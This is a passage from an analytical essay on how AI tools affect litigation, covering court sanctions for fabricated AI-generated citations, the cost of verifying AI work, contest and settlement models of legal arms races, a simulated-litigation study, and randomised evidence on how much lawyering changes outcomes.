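*Whiting* arose from lawsuits over a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. Bush lists more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in the briefs for three appeals. The court ordered the two lawyers to supply copies of every case they had cited, explain how they had checked them and say whether they had used AI. They replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it. The court fined each of them $15,000 and made them pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the judges did not expressly find that AI was to blame. They didn't need to, because lawyers must read a case before citing it, wherever the citation came from.

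Bush also thought that some genuine case law might have supported the appeal, but the court considered the appeal frivolous because of the lawyers' conduct. Bush wrote that judges would now have to verify everything these lawyers write. That loss of trust would be especially damaging to a frontier lab or a federal agency, because both expect to return to the same courts.

A client can also lose a case because of false citations. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months with 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). The judge struck the briefs and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims with prejudice, so they can't bring them again. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* reports that the lawyers had to pay a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 of the defendants' fees,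 and adds that the case is still ongoing. The judge ordered a local lawyer to pay 15 percent of the fees for failing to take a meaningful part in the case, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). The judge called the case a "notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

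In *Withers*, a dispute over legal fees between a lawyer and the City of Aberdeen, Mississippi, both sides cited cases that didn't exist. The city's briefs cited four and the plaintiff's brief cited two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi could not decide the city's request for summary judgment based on these briefs, and it cancelled the trial. In June 2026 it removed all four lawyers from the case, barred the two who had used AI from appearing in the district for two years, and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. It fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each.

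The city's lead lawyer argued that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake. The court gave her no credit for that and adopted another court's description of it as luck. Rules and embarrassment evidently don't stop every lawyer from filing fabricated material. The city's lawyer was a partner at a firm whose written policy required people to verify the software's output. The plaintiff's lead lawyer apologised in January, then filed more fabricated material in a bankruptcy case in March.

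The penalties are getting harsher. On June 3, 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in a precedential order, *LNU v. Blanche*, according to the law firm Steptoe.

### The opponent has to check too

Some courts now expect lawyers to find fabricated citations in their opponents' briefs. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't reported the fabrications. A Minneapolis court said in *Nuvola v. Wright* that lawyers must do a basic check of the cases the other side cites. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes both decisions.

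The harshest result it reports is from a dispute over custody of a dog. One lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer didn't notice they were fake and repeated them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases, but held that the dog owner who appealed had forfeited the argument because his lawyer hadn't raised it in time.

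Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it a slippery slope to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. That is a reasonable objection to fines, but a court can also refuse fees or relief, as these courts did.

Checking AI's work takes up the agency's time in the example even if the agency never uses AI. If the lab's model finds 200 obscure cases in minutes and the lab cites them in its brief, the agency's lawyers have to read them. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones. Later courts had cited the median case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for GPT-4o. A lab could therefore gain some advantage by giving its opponent more work, even if none of its arguments were better. Limits on the length of briefs restrict this tactic, and the agency can use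 AI to help with the reading.

### What the duty to check does to a lead

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. Judges apply an objective standard, so good faith doesn't excuse a lawyer who made no inquiry. The Sixth Circuit is stricter and expects lawyers to have personally read and verified every citation. A model can't sign a brief or lose a licence, so a person has to do this work or take the risk of skipping it.

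That puts a ceiling on how much faster AI can make a legal team. Suppose checking used to take 20 percent of the hours spent on a brief and lawyers must still do all of it by hand. If AI does everything else *s* times faster, the team as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/*s*)

An agency whose AI does the other work 10 times faster would produce briefs about 3.6 times as fast as before. A lab whose AI does it 100 times faster would produce them about 4.8 times as fast. The lab would therefore be only about a third faster than the agency, despite having a tool that is ten times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model would make the lab at most five times as fast as before. The 20 percent is only illustrative, and the true share may be higher if the model cites more cases or less familiar ones. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes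 that double-checking AI's work can use up all the hours the AI saved.

The calculation is about speed, though, and the lab may care more about quality. A brilliant argument takes no longer to check than a mediocre one with the same number of citations. And a rich lab fighting one crucial case can pay a dozen lawyers to read everything. The need to check the AI's work limits a lab that wants to bring hundreds of cases, or to answer every motion within hours, much more than one that wants to win a single challenge to one order.

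### Will better models and automatic checkers remove the limit?

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the recent fall in cases of fabricated citations, and regards hallucination as mostly a technical problem. If more people are using AI for court papers while fewer courts report fakes, the error rate per filing must be falling even faster than the number of reports. Software can also check whether a case exists, so a lab will have little excuse for citing a nonexistent one in 2027. The nonprofit Free Law Project, Hicks explains, offers a free service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its records.

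Other errors are harder to find. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some false case summaries written by models, and asked AI agents to find the errors. The table combines their results for GPT-5, which found the most errors, with the methods Hicks recommends. A citator is a service that records whether later courts have overturned a case.

| Error | What finds it | Share found by GPT-5 |
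|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist, or has another case's reference | Automatic lookup | Over 80% |
| Wrong page number | A database with official page numbers | 52.8% |
| Altered quotation | Comparison with the original text | 95.2% |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | Careful reading | 83.2% |
| Real case that a court has since overturned | A citator | Not tested |
| Needless concession or dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Not tested |

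Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors, but only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found fewer of the errors (62.8 percent) but was right about more of the passages it flagged (76.1 percent). The two systems would probably miss many of the same errors, so running both would likely leave more undetected than the roughly 6 percent expected if their misses were independent.

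False alarms would also be a bigger nuisance in real use. Liu and colleagues put errors into half of the excerpts from briefs, and a careful lawyer's draft would contain far fewer. The longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations. If a checker wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, the lawyers would have to recheck about 50 sound citations.

Some of these failures have little to do with how capable the model is. Many page numbers are available only in paid databases, and GPT-5 often ran out of its 30 permitted steps before it had checked everything. A lab or a federal agency could pay for the databases and allow more steps. Both models are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Checking whether a case exists and whether a quotation is accurate will probably soon take very little human time.

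The last two rows of the table are different. Hicks cites new research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Checking the citations alone would not reveal a needless concession, because every case in the brief might be real and accurately described. A lawyer also has to know what the client wants and what the team argued before. A superhuman model might not make such mistakes, but the lab's lawyers would need a reason to believe that before they stopped checking.

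Lawyers could also still have a duty to check citations after AI stops fabricating them. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to UNC Law Library, and Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations, quotations and descriptions of holdings, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. Neither development suggests that courts will soon rely on a machine's output alone. But Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry. If an automatic checker became more accurate than a tired associate, a judge could plausibly decide that running it was reasonable, and checking would then slow legal work much less.

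### Careless use and careful use

The sanctions cases are weak evidence of how good AI-assisted legal work can be. Nearly all of them involve someone who filed a model's output without reading the cases it cited, often a person who had no lawyer and used a free chatbot. A brief that a strong model drafted and three specialists checked would not appear in Charlotin's database, however good it was.

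But money and reputation don't guarantee care. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026. People check less when a tool is usually right, so a better model could make the remaining errors harder to catch. A lab could guard against this by planting a few false citations in its own drafts and counting how many its reviewers find before the real brief is filed.

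## What happens when both sides gain the same tools

If the lab and the agency had the same model and checked its work equally well, neither would necessarily win more often than before. Curl and colleagues expect this kind of arms race, in which both sides do more work to reach the same result. Lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to stop it, because they are paid for the extra work even if the client gains nothing.

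### What happened when documents became digital

The main historical evidence for this argument comes from discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. A party can run up its opponent's costs by requesting far more documents than it needs, and the opponent can retaliate by hiding an important memo among thousands of irrelevant pages. Curl and colleagues mention one litigant that printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper so that they were hard to read and made the other side's lawyers feel sick.

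Digital documents could have made discovery cheaper, since software can search in seconds what a junior lawyer used to read page by page, but there were also far more documents to search. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average spending on lawsuits with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Discovery accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs when the parties use it. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that litigants produce more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

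These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Spending rose by 74 percent, but American consumer prices rose by about 25 percent over the same years, so the real increase was about 40 percent. The companies may also have faced more lawsuits or larger ones. The trade association has an interest in showing that discovery is wasteful, because its members defend clients who often have to produce the documents. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence is too limited for confident causal claims. They cite the law professor Alexandra Lahav, who thinks lawyers exaggerate the problem but mainly argues that nobody has enough data to be sure. The history still shows that the total bill can stay high even when the cost of searching each document falls sharply.

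Extra legal work isn't always wasted. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016, and the law professor John Coates attributes the growth to useful responses to new legal risks.

If the lab challenged the agency's order, discovery would matter little because the court would usually work from the agency's record. But if the agency sued the lab for breaking a rule, discovery would matter a lot, since the lab would hold most of the documents. Both sides would have AI to request, sort and read them. Federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, so a judge might well allow broader requests once each document costs less to review.

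### Lawyers on both sides

The discovery figures cover costs but not who won. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, by Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, has better evidence on outcomes. It covers 814 wage disputes between New Jersey municipalities and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. The table gives the share of cases that the employer won.

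| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has no lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer has a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

A party with a lawyer won 22 to 30 percentage points more often than a party without one, whether or not the other side had a lawyer. But when both had lawyers, the employer won about as often as when neither did, and the small difference is not statistically significant. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by hiring a lawyer, so both hire one, and they end up with about the same chance of winning as before but with legal bills to pay.

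The parties seem to have learned this slowly. Both sides had lawyers in 30 percent of cases in 1978 and in 67 percent from 1990 to 1995. The fees were small compared with the stakes, and Ashenfelter and colleagues calculate that a lawyer was worth the money even in a dispute over the pay of only five to ten employees.

Outcomes were also similar in a Pittsburgh court's arbitration programme, where plaintiffs received 60 percent of what they claimed when neither side had a lawyer and 65 percent when both did. If the plaintiff's lawyer took the usual third of the award, the plaintiff kept about 43 percent of the claim. The gap was wider in Californian custody disputes, where mothers won physical custody in 75 percent of cases without lawyers and 65 percent of cases with lawyers on both sides.

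Nobody assigned the lawyers at random, so some of the apparent benefit may come from lawyers turning down weak cases. That is less of a worry in New Jersey, where a lawyer could strengthen a case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. After controlling for the offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues still found that a lawyer raised a party's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. But having a lawyer instead of none may matter much more than having the better of two good AI models.

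### A model of the race

Economists analyse such races with a contest model, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to the other side's. Gordon Tullock introduced the standard version in 1980 (Corchón, *The theory of contests*). Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, adapted it to lawsuits by making success depend on the defendant's true degree of fault as well as on effort.

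Suppose the lab spends *x* dollars on the case and the agency spends *y*. With AI added to the standard function, the lab's chance of winning is

*p* = *m*(*kx*)<sup>*r*</sup> / (*m*(*kx*)<sup>*r*</sup> + *y*<sup>*r*</sup>)

The productivity ratio, *k*, is the amount of effective legal work the lab gets per dollar, divided by the amount the agency gets. Decisiveness, *r*, is how strongly differences in legal work affect the outcome, with zero meaning they have no effect. The merits of the case are represented by *m*, the lab's odds of winning if both sides do equal work. If the lab would have a 10 percent chance of winning, its odds are one to nine, so *m* is 1/9.

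If winning is worth *V* to each side, the lab chooses *x* to maximise *pV* − *x*, and the agency chooses *y* to maximise (1 − *p*)*V* − *y*. An extra dollar from the lab raises *p* by *rp*(1 − *p*)/*x*. An extra dollar from the agency lowers it by *rp*(1 − *p*)/*y*. Each side keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which gives

*x* = *y* = *rp*(1 − *p*)*V*

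Both sides therefore spend the same amount, even if one has a much stronger case or much better AI. The value of an extra dollar depends on how close the contest is, and it is equally close for both of them. Corchón proves that this holds for any contest between two parties with equal stakes and equal costs in which only the ratio of their efforts matters. Since *x* equals *y*, the spending cancels out of the first formula:

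*p* = *mk*<sup>*r*</sup> / (1 + *mk*<sup>*r*</sup>)

This result holds when *r* is no greater than one. Above that, the weaker side in a lopsided case may do better by giving up. The table gives the lab's chance of winning for several values of *r*.

| Decisiveness (*r*) | Even merits, *k* = 2 | Even merits, *k* = 10 | 10% case, *k* = 2 | 10% case, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
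| 0.25 | 54% | 64% | 12% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | 14% | 26% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 18% | 53% |

If *r* is one, a lab that gets twice as much from each dollar wins 67 percent of evenly balanced cases, and a lab that gets ten times as much wins 91 percent. The tenfold lead is a big edge, but it raises a case with a 10 percent chance of winning only to about even odds. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require *k*<sup>*r*</sup> to be 81, which means an 81-fold lead if *r* is one and a 6,561-fold lead if *r* is 0.5. Whether a decisive edge is plausible therefore depends heavily on *r*, which has to be estimated from evidence about real cases. The New Jersey figures aren't enough to do this. An employer with the only lawyer had odds about 3.5 times as good as when neither side had one, but that is an estimate of *k*<sup>*r*</sup> and doesn't separate *k* from *r*.

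If AI makes both sides ten times as productive, *k* is still one, so neither the lab's chance of winning nor anyone's spending changes. If the case is evenly balanced, winning is worth $100 million to each side and *r* is one, each side spends $25 million both before and after AI. The only change is that the two sides together produce ten times as much legal work, which is the result Curl and colleagues predict. With equal stakes and equal tools, the formula also gives a just outcome for any value of *r*, in Hirshleifer and Osborne's sense that the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's degree of fault.

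A one-sided lead, by contrast, reduces spending. If only the lab became ten times as productive, each side would spend about $8.3 million instead of $25 million, because the case would no longer be close enough to justify spending more. Lower legal bills therefore don't prove that AI has made litigation fairer.

### When equal gains don't cancel

Equal tools don't produce equal chances if one side has more at stake. In Corchón's analysis, each side spends in proportion to its stakes. If the lab has four times as much at stake as the agency, it spends four times as much and wins an evenly balanced case 80 percent of the time when *r* is one. Giving both sides the same AI doesn't change that figure. If the agency instead had twice as much at stake as the lab, its higher spending would cancel the lab's twofold lead in AI.

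But an agency can't always spend what a case is worth to it. If the agency in the $100 million case has only $5 million to spend, and the merits are even and the tools equal, the lab does best by spending about $17 million. That is less than the $25 million it would spend against an unconstrained opponent, and it wins 78 percent of the time.

The cancelling also depends on the assumption that only the ratio of the two sides' work matters. Corchón describes other contest functions in which the difference matters instead. In one version, with illustrative numbers, a lead of one unit of work would give the lab a 62 percent chance of winning, and a lead of ten units would give it 99 percent. If AI multiplied everyone's work by ten, a lead of one unit would become a lead of ten, so the same tools would greatly help whichever side was already ahead. Corchón objects that such functions give different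 answers depending on whether effort is measured in dollars or cents. This objection is a good reason to prefer ratios in a theory, but it isn't evidence about how judges respond to briefs.

A lab with a better model than the agency's could also eventually stop gaining a legal edge from it. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that some legal doctrines are only so complicated and that courts often impose strict page limits. Once both sides have found every argument worth making and filled their pages with the best ones, further progress in AI saves money but changes little else.

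The most important objection for weak cases comes from *Argumentation Quantity and Quality* (Osório and Luppi, 2019). The formula above implies that a party can win any case with enough good work, as long as *r* is above zero. Osório and Luppi think that even an infinite amount of argument may not be enough. In their model, a fixed fraction of each side's arguments is solid, and the opponent can exploit the rest. A side can never win more often than that fraction.

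Suppose 60 percent of the lab's arguments are solid and 90 percent of the agency's are. With equal stakes and equal tools, the lab wins 35 percent of the time. A tenfold lead in AI raises that to about 55 percent, and no lead can raise it above 60 percent. In the earlier formula, with *r* at one, a tenfold lead raises the lab's chance of winning from 35 percent to 84 percent.

A lot depends on whether the strength of a side's arguments is fixed. To keep their model simple, Osório and Luppi assume it is, but they mention that effort could also improve it. A superhuman system would be valuable largely because it could strengthen a side's case by finding better arguments, and neither formula captures this well. If the agency's lawyers would never find the crucial argument, however long they worked, no finite value of *k* describes the gap between the two sides. But if the agency's order rests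 on a clear statute and a careful record, there may be no better argument for the lab to find.

### Pressure to settle

Lower trial costs also get a party better settlement terms, as the example of Quincy and Genevieve showed. The size of the gain is easy to calculate if both sides expect the same judgment, *E*, and split the difference between the plaintiff's minimum and the defendant's maximum. The settlement is then

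*S* = *E* + (*C*<sub>D</sub> − *C*<sub>P</sub>)/2

where *C*<sub>D</sub> is the defendant's cost and *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's. With an expected judgment of 50 and costs of 10 each, they settle for 50. If the trial would cost the plaintiff only 2 and the defendant 30, they settle for 64. The plaintiff gains 14 without any improvement in its case.

The formula also applies when the lab is the defendant. If the agency sues for a penalty with an expected value of 50, and a trial would cost the lab 2 and the agency 30, the lab pays 36 to settle. But the agency might refuse such a deal, because other companies would then expect the same terms.

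The formula also shows why parties are tempted to abuse discovery. Each dollar a party makes its opponent spend improves its own settlement by 50 cents, and each dollar it spends itself worsens the settlement by 50 cents. A request that costs $100 to draft and $10,000 to answer is therefore worth $4,950 to the party that sends it. If AI cuts only the cost of drafting requests, this tactic becomes slightly more profitable and much easier to repeat. If AI also cuts the cost of answering to $100, the sender gains nothing.

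Equal tools thus protect both sides from this kind of pressure, and equally low costs leave the settlement at 50. But lower costs also make weak threats more credible. If the expected judgment is 5 and a trial would cost each side 10, the plaintiff would lose money by going to trial, so the defendant can ignore the threat. If AI cuts each side's cost to 2, the plaintiff would gain 3 from a trial, so the defendant can no longer ignore the threat and the case settles for 5.

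### Simulated litigants

Direct evidence on AI litigants competing with one another is scarce. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates litigation in which a plaintiff and a defendant choose from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, asking for sanctions or offering to settle. Software applies simplified procedural rules. A simulated judge rules on motions and sanctions at random, with probabilities that depend on whether the judge is permissive or strict.

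Badhe compared four policies, or ways of choosing moves. The win rates in the table count a settlement as half a win. The ratings come from a tournament in which every policy played every other, and a higher rating is better.

| Policy | How it chooses a move | Win rate | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Learned by trial and error over 300 games | 0.74 | −97.6 |
| Tactic selector with GPT-4o | Picks a tactic, such as delay, then asks GPT-4o for a move that fits it | 0.57 | 99.6 |
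| GPT-4o alone | Asks GPT-4o for a move | 0.43 | 95.9 |
| Hand-written rules | Follows fixed instructions | 0.25 | −97.9 |

The win rates and the ratings conflict. The trained network won most often and the hand-written rules won least often, yet their ratings are nearly the same. Badhe suggests that the ratings favour a policy that stays close to most opponents and rarely loses badly, even if it wins slightly less often. That could explain a small discrepancy, but hardly one this large. The choice of opponents may be a better explanation. The network trained only against the hand-written rules, and in the tournament it had an advantage only over them. If the win rates include more games against that weak opponent, they overstate the network's strength. Until someone resolves the conflict, the simulation doesn't establish which policy is best.

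The policies found sequences of moves that ran up the other side's costs while staying within the rules. In one example, a party kept making moderate requests for documents and offered to settle in between. This is less surprising given that Badhe rewarded the trained network directly for increasing its opponent's burden. The hand-written rules put far more procedural pressure on opponents than any other policy but won the fewest games.

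The average pressure score was 24.6 at the lowest sanction setting and 25.7 at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error, so the averages don't support Badhe's claim that stricter sanctions reliably reduce such pressure.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, and the simulated judge never reads an argument, so the win rates can't give a realistic value for *k* or *r*. Badhe also hasn't tested the results against real cases. A toy simulation like this can show that simplified rules permit a harmful sequence of moves, which people can then look for in the real rules, but it can't show how often litigants would use that sequence or how a real judge would react.

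Two of the policies used the same GPT-4o model, and the one with a tactic selector did better on both measures, although the difference in ratings was small. If that also holds outside the simulation, an agency could buy the lab's model and still lag behind because the lab's lawyers use it more skillfully.

### Whether cheap AI helps the weaker side

Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones argue in *Force Multiplier?* that generative AI can deepen existing inequalities when lawyers differ in their competence with it, but that with education and supervision it can narrow them instead. The contest model helps explain why both are possible.

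Suppose the lab's lawyers do four units of effective work for every unit the agency's lawyers do. If the merits are even and *r* is one, the lab wins 80 percent of the time. If AI multiplies both sides' work by five, the lab still wins 80 percent. But if AI adds four units to each side, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.6 and the lab wins only 62 percent. The Minnesota trial in which AI improved weak drafts and harmed some strong ones fits the second case better, although it involved students. If some lawyers can get much more out of a model than others, that would push the ratio the other way.

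Patent litigation illustrates how cheap AI could help plaintiffs who couldn't afford to sue before. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey which found that patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost $1 million to litigate, or $500,000 per side. At that cost, a $900,000 claim with a 50 percent chance of success isn't worth taking to trial, because its expected value is only $450,000. If AI halves both sides' costs, a trial becomes worth $200,000 to the plaintiff, and under the settlement formula the defendant pays $450,000 instead of nothing.

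The law firm Fish & Richardson predicts such changes in *The AI Arms Race in Patent Litigation*. It says a complex patent case traditionally needed potential damages of tens of millions of dollars to justify its cost. It expects AI to lower that threshold, help plaintiffs choose stronger claims and let them press defendants on more fronts at once. Defendants also get new tools, especially better searches for prior art (earlier publications or products that could invalidate the patent). The firm still concludes that defendants' workloads will rise, but it offers no data and has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need sophisticated lawyers.

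Insurers have traditionally been the stronger side in injury claims, partly because they know what they paid in millions of earlier settlements, most of which never became public. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers, Plaintiff Bar Wage AI Arms Race*, insurers have used software for 30 years to value claims, but claimants' lawyers are now catching up. EvenUp has pooled settlement data from more than 2,000 law firms, and in January 2026 the start-up Mighty launched an AI agent that negotiates with insurers' AI on behalf of injured people.

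Better forecasts could lead to more settlements if both sides' models agreed, but they might not. In an article for Insurance Thought Leadership, Daniel Ivtsan imagines a claimant's AI that values a case at $850,000 and an insurer's AI that values it at $320,000, with each side treating its own figure as the truth. Ivtsan works for a company that sells technology to lawyers, but he acknowledges the lack of evidence. Insurers might use AI to reject weak claims that they used to settle for a few thousand dollars, or they might pay such claims faster because evaluating them costs less. No published study shows that either has happened.

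Both examples suggest that cheap legal AI could hurt a frontier lab. A rich company is an attractive defendant, and people who could never have afforded to sue it may soon be able to. The agency could benefit too, especially if the lab's expensive lawyers were already doing almost everything that could help their client. But *k* stays above one until the agency has a model as good as the lab's internal one.

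## How much better lawyering changes who wins

Better AI helps the lab only as far as legal work affects outcomes. In the contest model, this effect is called decisiveness, or *r*. Decisiveness is hard to measure because lawyers and clients choose each other. A famous litigator may win often by arguing well or by turning down weak cases, and the win rate alone doesn't show which. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reviewed dozens of American studies of representation in civil cases and trusted only two, both of them randomised.

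### Lawyers assigned by chance

Some of the best evidence comes from murder cases in Philadelphia. From April 1993, a court clerk assigned every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this rotation to compare more than 3,100 defendants from 1994 to 2005.

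Many defendants changed lawyers early on. At arraignment, public defenders represented only 59 percent of the defendants the clerk had sent to them and 16 percent of the rest. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups by the clerk's original assignments, then scaled up the difference to account for the changes. Courts gave life sentences to 19.5 percent of the defendants sent to the public defenders and 26.2 percent of the others. Dividing that 6.7-point gap by the 44-point gap in representation gives an estimated reduction of about 15 points in the chance of a life sentence for defendants represented by a public defender.

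After controlling for criminal history and other factors, Anderson and Heaton estimate that having a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points and expected time in prison by 24 percent. They also estimate that it lowered the chance of a murder conviction by 11 points, from 56.5 percent. That result is less certain, because without the controls it shrinks to 5 points and is no longer statistically significant. About 80 percent of defendants were convicted of at least one charge, whether or not they had a public defender.

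The public defenders' clients were 21 points more likely to plead guilty, so much of the benefit probably came from better plea bargains rather than better results at trial. The defenders had salaries, investigators and two lawyers on every case. The private lawyers received low flat fees, which made thorough preparation unprofitable, and Anderson and Heaton's interviews suggest that poor preparation was the main cause of the gap. The study therefore compares well-prepared lawyers with badly prepared ones, and AI could make preparation cheap for everyone.

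Greiner and Pattanayak found a much smaller effect in Massachusetts, where Harvard law students represented people in appeals over unemployment benefits. The students had more requests than they could handle, so the researchers chose at random which of 207 claimants would be offered help. Of those offered help, 76 percent won, compared with 72 percent of the rest. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −6 to +16 points, so a useful benefit is still possible. Perhaps 39 percent of the claimants without an offer found a representative elsewhere, which would hide part of any effect. The offer clearly delayed the decision, by about two weeks, and claimants who would have won anyway probably had to wait longer for their money.

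Two trials of legal help for tenants facing eviction had different results. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports a trial in a Massachusetts district court in which some tenants were offered full representation and the others got only limited help. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) found no statistically significant effect in a similar trial in a housing court. Neither trial was large. The district court trial had 129 cases (J-PAL, *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*), and the housing court trial had 184 (J-PAL, *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*).

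A lawyer seems to matter less when the decision-maker does part of the lawyer's job. The slides for *Randomized Evaluation*, a talk about the two eviction trials, suggest why their results differed. In the district court, the legal aid provider sought out tenants, screened them and fought their landlords aggressively. In the housing court, the lawyers were more inclined to broker deals, and court specialists pushed nearly every case towards settlement whether or not the tenant had a lawyer. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that the hearings in the unemployment appeals may similarly have been friendly to people without lawyers. They also suggest that the issues may have been simple, or that people who phone a law school for help may be unusually capable.

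### What these effects imply for *r*

In the contest formula, better lawyering multiplies a party's odds of winning by *k*<sup>*r*</sup> if the opponent's work stays the same, where *k* is the party's effective legal work with the better lawyer divided by its effective legal work without that lawyer. The table applies this to the estimates above.

| Outcome | With less help | With more help | Odds multiplied by |
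|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a murder conviction | 43.5% | 54.5% | 1.6 |
| Avoiding a life sentence | 73.8% | 89.9% | 3.2 |
| Winning an unemployment appeal | 71.7% | 76.4% | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Keeping a home, district court | about 33% | about 67% | about 4 |

The New Jersey employers who had the only lawyer in a wage dispute improved their odds of winning by a factor of about 3.5, so the larger effects are fairly similar across very different settings. None is close to the factor of 81 needed to raise a 10 percent chance of winning to 90 percent. Multiplying the odds by 4 would raise that chance only to 31 percent.

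*r* remains uncertain because nobody measured *k*. If the Philadelphia defenders did twice as much effective work as the private lawyers, *r* would be about 0.6 for murder convictions and 1.7 for life sentences. If they did four times as much, the figures would be 0.3 and 0.8. Even one court may not have a single value of *r*, so applying any of these numbers to a dispute between a lab and an agency would be risky.

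### Elite advocates and real judges

Expensive lawyers are rarely assigned to cases at random, so the evidence about them is weaker. The US Solicitor General's office, which represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, is one example of an elite specialist. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) cites figures from the political scientist Robert Scigliano showing that a typical party defending a lower court's ruling in the Supreme Court won about one-third of the time. The government won 56 percent of the cases it defended in 1964–66, so its odds of winning were about 2.5 times as good.

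Skill was only one of Scigliano's explanations. The Court also tended to agree with the government on legal doctrine, and the Solicitor General had gained the justices' trust, partly by appealing only a tenth of the defeats the government could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. When justices or their clerks wanted to find the key issues in a complicated case quickly, they reportedly turned to the government's brief. These figures are 60 years old, but a lab would still find it hard to gain that kind of reputation with a better model, and in the example the lab's opponent would have it.

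Experiments with judges raise doubts about how much legal argument matters. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn 2016), 32 US federal judges spent 55 minutes on an appeal adapted from a real case in an international tribunal. The experiment varied whether a weak precedent supported one side and whether the defendant had certain legally irrelevant characteristics. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

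The sample was small, and the finding about sympathy has not held up in every study. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions.

Neither experiment compared a good brief with a brilliant one, so neither measures *r* directly. If judges often ignore a helpful precedent, a model that finds more precedents will win fewer cases than the quality of its research would suggest. But if a defendant's character can sway judges without their admitting it, an advocate who understood this could gain a lot by telling the client's story well. A lab would probably find it harder to seem sympathetic than an individual defendant would.

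### Why win rates mislead

A lab could gain a large edge without winning a larger share of its judgments, because its opponents would stop fighting the cases they expected to lose. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) developed the classic model of this effect, and *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the model and tests it against later evidence. In the model, as in the example of Quincy and Genevieve, a case goes to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate by enough to outweigh the extra cost of a trial.

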